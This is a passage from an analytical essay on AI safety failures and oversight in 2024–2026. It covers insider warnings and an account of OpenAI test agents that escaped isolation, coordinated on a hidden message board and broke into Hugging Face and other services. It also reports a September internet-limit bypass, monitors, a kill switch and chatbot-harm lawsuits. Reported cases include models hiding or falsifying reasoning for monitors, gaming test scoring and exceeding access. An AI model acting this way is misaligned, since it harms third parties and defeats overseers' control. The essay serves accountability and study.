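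Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. This was his most useful claim for outsiders because it could be checked against the company's records of chip use. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Jeremy Kahn later reported in Fortune, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that share. Leike joined Anthropic within the month, so he had a possible motive for criticising a rival, but that doesn't change how many chips his team had.

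Most people leaving OpenAI at the time would have risked a lot of money by speaking as he did. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign, expecting to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

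Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Piper then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. Within a week of her first report, OpenAI had released most former employees from the promise and said it had never taken away anyone's earned shares and would not do so. Until then, silence from former staff had been very weak evidence that they were satisfied.

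On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to support open discussion of them. They also asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to protect those who went public after other routes had failed. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who goes public may be wrong about the danger or reveal something that helps an attacker. The signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets, but a company and its critics could easily disagree about what counts as one.

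All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and later that year it published its policy on raising concerns. Outsiders can read the policy but can't learn from it how many people have used the hotline or how long they waited for an answer. In July 2026, far more staff publicly signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, though some of their chief executives had signed it too.

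### The departures of 2026

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week in February 2026. Their reasons had little in common. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but also of crises that went well beyond AI. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it had begun putting ads in ChatGPT, which she thought would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. Two co-founders of xAI said friendly goodbyes, while Musk suggested that he had pushed them out. Counting all four departures as safety warnings would overstate the evidence they provide.

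Dismissals are even harder to interpret. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tech Brew, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January over alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but people who raise concerns can also commit misconduct, and outsiders can't tell whether her objections were connected to her dismissal. An independent reviewer with access to her personnel file would have a better chance of finding out.

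In the autumn Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and David Robinson left OpenAI. Robinson left because he had lost faith in learning from failures after they happen. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI safety institute, put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%, and that Coxon had made a similar prediction. The newspaper notes that nobody can test such predictions. Giving up a well-paid job over a warning is good evidence that people believe it, but others still need to know what they saw.

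### What unnamed staff told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had sold, and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

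Some sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Others feared that their executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought those executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when that was costly, citing the delay to training a recent model. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the central claim that the companies have models they cannot yet release safely.

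Insiders are the best witnesses to what happens before a release, because hardly anyone else is present, but they choose whether to speak. Suppose two AI companies each employ 5,000 people. At the first, 500 are seriously alarmed, and 4% of them talk to a reporter. At the second, 2,500 are just as alarmed, but only 0.8% of them talk. The reporter hears from 20 employees at each company, so she can't tell whether a tenth or half of the staff share their alarm.

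Press reports based on employee accounts can make a company look worse than it is, because contented employees have little reason to call a reporter. They can also make it look better, because worried employees who own valuable shares or fear for their jobs may keep quiet. Readers can't tell from the number of sources whether these effects cancel out. When sources are unnamed, readers also can't tell whether a person works on safety or in sales, or whether five people are repeating what one colleague told them.

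The evidence needed to support a staff member's claim depends on what is being claimed. One engineer with a dated log can establish that a model gave a false account of its reasoning, even if everyone else at the company is happy. A claim about what "many employees" believe needs a survey of all staff, ideally run by an outside body that publishes the results and the response rate. A claim that executives ignored a warning needs the warning itself, the date they received it and any reply they gave, which is another reason for companies to keep such records.

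Six days after the Axios report, Altman and Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI's models had become harder to monitor as they became more capable. This supports part of what the sources said, and it is especially convincing because the two had a reason to deny it. The claim that executives put profit first has less support, because both companies gave up launches or delayed training in 2026. Those decisions don't refute the claim, since executives who are careful with one model can still be careless with the next.

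### Seven steps after a failure

If a warning fails to get through, the next chance to limit the damage comes when staff discover that something has gone wrong. A good response has these steps:

1. Stop the activity, even if nobody yet understands the cause.
2. Contain the damage, for example by cancelling stolen passwords, and preserve the records that investigators will need.
3. Tell the people affected, so that they can protect themselves.
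4. Investigate the causes, including decisions that people made long before the last mistake.
5. Publish the findings, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
6. Change the practice that allowed the failure.
7. Check that the change works, preferably with someone who did not design it.

A company can take the first three steps within hours, but the others may take weeks. Once staff have contained the damage, they can easily feel the problem is over and restart work before anyone has investigated the cause. OpenAI did this in early July 2026, shortly before the worst of the Hugging Face incident.

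### The Hugging Face incident

While OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, a large group of agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI's technical account, that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the agents had hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

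The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using an unapproved message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, then makes repairs and resumes its tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
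| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

### A warning that stopped short

Someone at OpenAI saw part of the problem about six weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. They therefore treated the outage as a security fault, fixed it and let the tests continue. The fix wiped the message board, but the agents built another within days.

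OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, though one odd message among thousands of test runs may not have looked important in May. With a shared record of such observations, whoever investigated the July outage could have searched for other reports about the same system and found that agents had been misusing it for weeks. If the May team told nobody, OpenAI would need to make reporting easier or safer. If they told someone who didn't pass it on, OpenAI would need a deadline for passing on reports and a second route for raising them.

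OpenAI has since drawn up clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the people on duty now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

### Who noticed, and who told whom

Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It was also the first to disclose the attack publicly. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it learned who was behind the attack. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

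OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of that first disclosure, without realising that its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen login details that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

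OpenAI went public a day after it connected the attack to its own agents. Nearly all of the ten days in Tom's Hardware's headline passed before then, though the headline could suggest that OpenAI hid what it knew. The worse failure was that OpenAI had not noticed hundreds of its own agents attacking another company for about a week, even after that company had published a description of the attack.

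OpenAI was slower than Hugging Face to explain what happened. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the two companies' accounts on 29 July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI had promised a technical report, with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, but had given no date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, 36 days after admitting its involvement. That is not long for a complicated investigation, but other companies were running similar tests in the meantime and would have benefited from an early list of what to check.

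### What the investigations found

OpenAI published its own report, and METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a separate analysis the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

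OpenAI found several causes that had more to do with its own decisions than with any one agent. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The company had set tasks that might have no solution and had not taught its models to stop safely when they got stuck. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising an impossible task or asking for help.

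OpenAI had also run the tests with fewer safeguards than its customers get, to measure the models' full abilities. This is sensible, but it makes safety depend entirely on the isolated environment. In later experiments, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual setup and instructions could make attempts to compromise its systems more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI was not running its monitors for bad behaviour on these tests, although they already covered many training runs and most internal coding.

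A critical LessWrong post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the agents, and that the warning signs grew during training and were not well hidden. OpenAI's own figures largely support this. When it reviewed a training run that had helped produce the main model, it found that the model had probed its surroundings and contacted other agents increasingly often as training went on.

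Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood, to examine only 7 to 13 July. That week includes most of the agents' attack but not the warning in May, the decision to resume testing after the outage, or the discovery on 19 July. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on OpenAI's investigation of itself for information about the organisational failures. OpenAI was frank about several of them, but as Sagan's study of nuclear weapons suggests, a company has reasons to examine its own managers less closely than its models.

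### The replay and its limits

By late October, OpenAI had extended its monitors to all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations. To see what difference this would have made in July, it replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with the extended monitors running. Business Today reports that in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

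The replay was a good test, but OpenAI had already improved its monitors using what it learned from the July incident. The result therefore shows that the monitors can catch a repeat of that incident, but it is only weak evidence that they would catch an attack that looks different. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* also notes that OpenAI made the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

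An alert also has to reach someone who will act on it. In May, the tests went ahead even though people had already seen some of what the new monitors are designed to detect. A 30-hour warning helps only if the person on duty knows she is allowed to stop the run.

### September 2026

A real incident soon gave OpenAI better evidence than a replay that its new monitors worked. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. The consequences were small, but the company had spent the summer trying to prevent this kind of escape. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

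Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff confused about whether it should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If this alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule, staff took about five times as long as the rule allows.

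So OpenAI had learned to notice an escape quickly but not to act on it quickly. In July, a three-hour delay after an alert that came 30 hours before the break-in would still have left 27 hours to act. A faster group of agents might not leave that much time.

OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption proved false. Because OpenAI had written it down, staff could see at once that the argument for continuing the run no longer held. The company stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training that model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

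Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days are counted from the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause only afterwards, so the wider pause may have been shorter. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training.

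In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on an earlier OpenAI model that had misbehaved in internal use, Zvi Mowshowitz warned that a company can learn from failures only if it looks for the underlying problem, and that just patching each failure as it appears will lead to a worse one. By that standard, OpenAI did better in September than in early July, because it searched for other ways out instead of closing only the one it had found. But the search also showed how much the August repairs had missed.

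OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness they found that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the two groups described several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors.

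### A faster way to stop

On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job needs permission from Control Room whenever it requests output from a model. If someone withdraws that permission, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all jobs lose access. Staff therefore no longer have to rely on a job to shut itself down correctly, which was one of the problems in September.

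The 35 seconds begin only when someone, or a monitoring system, has decided to stop the job. In September, the decision and the manual stop together took about 150 minutes, and it is unclear how long each took. If staff spent most of that time debating whether to act, a faster switch would have saved little time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or figures on how often staff have used the system and how many of the stops were false alarms. The company could provide some of the missing information by running regular drills, in which it stages a fake escape at an unannounced time and publishes how long staff took to stop it.

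### Anthropic, Meta and the Australian government

Other companies besides OpenAI have had models attack real systems during testing. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April, and Anthropic blamed the breaches on faulty configuration. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. In a news story reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta attributed its incident to a mistake by an outside testing company. A company that hires outside testers therefore has to check their safeguards too.

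Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, but up to about three months after the earliest of Anthropic's own incidents. Both companies were slow to discover that their tests had reached real systems, or at least slow to say so. A victim had already published evidence of OpenAI's attack. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins at once, which might mean it looked back through its records after hearing about Hugging Face. That would be a good use of another company's failure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

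OpenAI handled another case worse. During internal training and testing, its models reached Australian government websites without permission, including a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government late. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, a Russian news report, notes that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and admitted the company had responded badly.

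Hugging Face had detected its intruder, so it could protect itself before OpenAI called. An organisation that has noticed nothing depends on the AI company to tell it. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and many of them may have first learned of it from OpenAI. A company has the least incentive to disclose an intrusion that the victim has missed, because nobody else is likely to reveal it. A fixed deadline for telling those affected, starting when staff first suspect an intrusion, would make it harder to stay silent.

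The pauses that followed all these incidents differed in scope as well as length.

| Company and start | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | A service it used for training | Some work resumed later under tighter controls |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
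| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Up to 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |

These pauses slowed work the companies badly wanted to finish, and OpenAI described significant costs and delays. It is hard to judge from their length alone whether the pauses were sufficient. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and another model escaped 23 days later. As with a release, a company should set the conditions for restarting in advance, such as requiring the new controls to pass a test run by someone outside the team.

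### Why a check at release comes too late

Even a perfect review just before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack or the September escape. It also would not have prevented Anthropic's and Meta's incidents, which Axios describes as part of testing before deployment. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so that model would never have had such a review.

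Staff may test an unfinished model for months, at full strength and with some safeguards switched off, before they know what it can do. Some of these risks are necessary, because a company that never tests its model's ability to attack computers can't choose suitable safeguards for customers. But the test needs its own safeguards, and staff need to check them before it starts.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, accepts much of this. The company now believes developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability may bring behaviour that nobody predicted. But even an incomplete document written before training would give staff something to compare with what they see, as one did on 20 September.

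Some of the people who spoke to Mills favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies and selling only products that draw on them. This would stop criminals from misusing those models directly. It would not prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, and it would remove the launch date that currently prompts a company to finish its tests, invite outside evaluators and publish a system card. A company that did this would have to hold the same review, with outsiders present, before its staff first let the model act autonomously.

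## Judging whether harm after a release was avoidable

Delaying a launch would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but other harms have followed a product's release. For each one, we can ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm, whether it had a safeguard or could have finished one within a feasible delay, and whether using the safeguard would probably have prevented the harm.

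Much of what the public knows about harm from chatbots comes from lawsuits, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote. A company's admission is stronger evidence, because the company has a reason not to make it, but it often covers only part of what happened. A court's finding would be stronger still, since both sides would have had a chance to dispute it.

### Bing Chat, February 2023

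Microsoft began letting the public try Bing Chat, a chatbot built on an early version of GPT-4, on 7 February 2023. Within ten days users had published conversations in which it insulted and threatened them. Kevin Roose of The New York Times described one in which it professed love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft found that very long conversations confused the model, and on 17 February it limited each conversation to five exchanges.

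Microsoft had some warning, because a user in India had complained on its support forum in November 2022, during an earlier trial, that the chatbot was hostile. Microsoft also needed only days to introduce the limit, so it could probably have avoided the episode. But the known harm was mostly distress and embarrassment, and the company argued that it could improve such an unfamiliar product only by letting people use it. A long delay would have been hard to justify when the harm was so small and could be fixed so quickly.

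### GPT-4o's hurried launch

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it soon became the model most people used in ChatGPT. A Washington Post report, carried by the Sun Journal, covers the single week of safety tests and mentions staff complaints about the haste. It describes the launch as the first big chance to apply OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one of the Post's three anonymous sources: "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

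Part of this account comes from a better source than anonymous staff. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that the timing had been tight and that this was "just not the best way to do it", as the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* reports. The company still officially maintained that it had not cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

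The single week refers to the tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside testers who worked with versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. They started about two months before the launch and continued for about six weeks after it, when their findings could no longer delay the release.

OpenAI rushed an important check on GPT-4o, but staff had expected the model to pass, and no public evidence links it to the kind of catastrophe those tests were meant to detect. The lawsuits are mostly about emotional dependence, delusions and suicide, and another month of testing for weapons risks would probably not have revealed those problems.

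In the system card it published that August, OpenAI noted that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, and it recommended further study. To blame the hurried launch for a later death, a plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI would have followed up on this hint of the danger in a slower review.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals that score GPT-4o's answers during reinforcement learning. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery, because people tend to reward answers that agree with them.

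OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually candid about the company's decision to launch a model update. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the model's excessive eagerness to please, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave the test results and user feedback more weight than the expert testers' impressions, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

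The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

This is the clearest avoidable failure in OpenAI's history of releases. The company's own testers had noticed the problem, though only vaguely. The safeguard was to keep the existing version running, which would have deprived the public of very little and prevented their exposure to the problem.

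The amount of harm that followed is much less clear. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about mental health. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time, but nobody has counted how many the update hurt in those few days.

OpenAI argues that tests will always miss some problems and that real use helps find them. The April update partly supports this, since two days of public use made obvious what the tests had missed. But the company could have learned the same thing from a smaller group. It said afterwards that it would sometimes have volunteers try a model and comment on it in an "alpha" phase before launch. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the figures looked good.

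### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with homework. PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny* describes how he came to confide in it and wrote in March 2025 that it was his only friend. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The flattering update came out two weeks later, so it cannot have contributed to his death, although the two stories often appear together.

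His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025. They allege that the chatbot validated their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and told him how to hide the evidence of a failed attempt, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025). Their *Complaint* (2025) also alleges that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing stopped the conversations. Their *First Amended Complaint* adds the allegation that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm before the GPT-4o launch and again in February 2025.

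OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argues that the complaint quotes selected parts of chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

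In its filing, OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The claim that his use was unforeseeable is the weakest part of the defence, because OpenAI already tested how its models answered questions about suicide, according to its own account of its launch process in spring 2025.

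On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. The engineer in the invented filter example found the same weakness, and testers can look for it before a launch. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks later. So if the allegation about the flagged messages is true, the company could detect the danger and could have built at least one more safeguard within a feasible delay.

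It is much harder to establish whether a safeguard would have saved Adam. The 100 referrals to help support OpenAI's case because they show that a safeguard was working. They also support the family's case, because a system that detects the same danger 100 times has had many chances to respond more strongly, such as by ending the conversation or alerting a parent. Neither side can show directly what Adam would have done if it had. In a civil case, the parents need to prove only that OpenAI's conduct more likely than not caused his death, the same standard as in the third test, but that still requires evidence about Adam's state of mind.

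### Where the lawsuits stand

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, placed 12 California cases in a single coordinated proceeding, including that of the Raines, who had opposed coordination. The order paused all 12 until a trial judge was in place. The proceeding later grew to 19 cases, according to *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, a notice from Lanier Law Firm, one of the plaintiffs' firms.

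A federal judge ruled in April 2026 that OpenAI must also defend a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) explains that the ruling depended on whether a similar state court case had displaced the federal one. Neither this ruling nor the February order addressed whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

Whether ChatGPT is legally a product is an open question. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) discusses OpenAI's argument that it is a service. If the courts agree, plaintiffs may lose their strict liability claims, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. They would then have to rely more on negligence, which requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. That requirement is closer to the three tests of avoidable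 harm.

Later cases raise different questions about timing. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old in Montreal, died in July 2025. Her mother's suit blames the rushed launch of GPT-4o, among other things, and alleges that Altman moved it up to beat Google. But the suit says Alice began telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in January 2024, four months before GPT-4o existed. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* has a heading that says OpenAI admits it got the GPT-4o launch wrong, but OpenAI used the phrase "the wrong call" about the April 2025 update.

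Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old former Amazon engineer with epilepsy, asked ChatGPT in January 2026 about reducing her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping it entirely in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died around 12 February, and the medical examiner attributed the death to epilepsy. Her neurologist said he would not have considered reducing the drug, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

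The complaint about Wan's death concerns a late withdrawal more than an early release. OpenAI had tried to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested and the company restored it for paying customers within days. It removed the model from consumer ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after Wan died. OpenAI responded that the model is no longer available and that newer ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent care. If so, a safer model was already in service while she was planning to stop her medication. Investigators could check this by repeatedly putting her questions to the models available that January and counting how often each produced a similar schedule.

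Lawsuits have continued since OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed the model from consumer ChatGPT. His parents say that 23 days before his death he asked the chatbot directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

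American states have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were not, especially for children. A state that sues over misleading claims usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, so it may win even where a family cannot. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the states' cases, too, as attacks on ChatGPT's design. Iowa also brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

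| | Alleged or reported | Admitted by OpenAI | Court findings on fault known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Leaders forced the tests for catastrophic risk into one week to beat Google | The launch was stressful, and one team member said it was not the best way to test | None |
| April 2025 update | The update encouraged delusions and risky decisions | Launching it was wrong, and some testers had doubts beforehand | None |
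| Adam Raine's death | ChatGPT encouraged him, and OpenAI ignored its own alerts | Safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but ChatGPT did not cause his death | None |
| Wan Bowen's death | GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from a vital drug | Newer models recognise urgent situations better | None |

### Grok and the edited photographs

The strongest case of large-scale avoidable harm involves xAI's chatbot Grok, which is built into Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok alter photographs others had posted. Many asked it to show real women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and some did the same with pictures of children. Grok often posted the results publicly beneath the original photograph, where the person in it could see them.

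Two estimates of the scale appeared in January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in 11 days. It classified the sample with software and checked the images that seemed to show children by hand. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which implies about 3 million sexualised images in total, or 190 a minute. About 100 images in the sample appeared to be sexualised pictures of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

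The New York Times examined 4.4 million images over nine days and made a more conservative estimate that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The figures differ partly because the campaign group also counted men and children and covered two more days.

Sampling error matters little for the larger number. For the images of children, it gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the difficulty of judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. A bigger problem is that the campaign group did not see users' requests and could not tell how many images showed people who had agreed to them, or how many photographs were already sexualised before Grok changed them. The number of victims is therefore unknown, though even a small share of 1.8 million would be many people.

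xAI introduced restrictions in stages:

1. In the first days of January, Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. This put the responsibility on users and left the tool unchanged.
2. On 9 January X limited image requests made in public posts to paying subscribers. Other people could still edit images free of charge through other parts of X and Grok's own app.
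3. On 14 January X announced that it would block Grok's account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes, for subscribers as well.
4. In mid-January, in the first of two rounds of tests, Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another. It complied with 45 of 55 requests for sexualised images, even when they said that the person had not consented. Reuters published the results on 3 February.

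Musk defended Grok by saying that it makes images only when users ask, that it refuses illegal requests, and that xAI fixes any bug that a clever attack reveals. He also said he knew of no naked images of minors. But in most of the offending requests, users simply asked for a bikini, which took no clever attack.

xAI could hardly have failed to foresee the problem. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media had reported that users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs on X. That August a reporter for The Verge found that Grok's video tool produced topless footage of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. X announced its block about three weeks after launching the feature, so a three-week delay might have been enough to build it. Reuters' results suggest that the safeguard was leaky or incomplete, but it did not have to be perfect. If it had stopped only half the images in the campaign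 group's estimate, it would have prevented 1.5 million.

Other "nudify" apps already existed, so some users would have made similar pictures without Grok. Their existence weakens the third test less than it seems to, because those apps did not post their results under the victim's own photograph on a major social network, and most people who typed a request to Grok on impulse would probably not have looked for one.

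Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. California's attorney general ordered xAI on 16 January to stop producing such images. Britain's and Ireland's data protection authorities started inquiries in February. The authorities saw a case to examine, but these steps don't show that they had found a breach.

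### GPT-2 and the misuse that did not arrive

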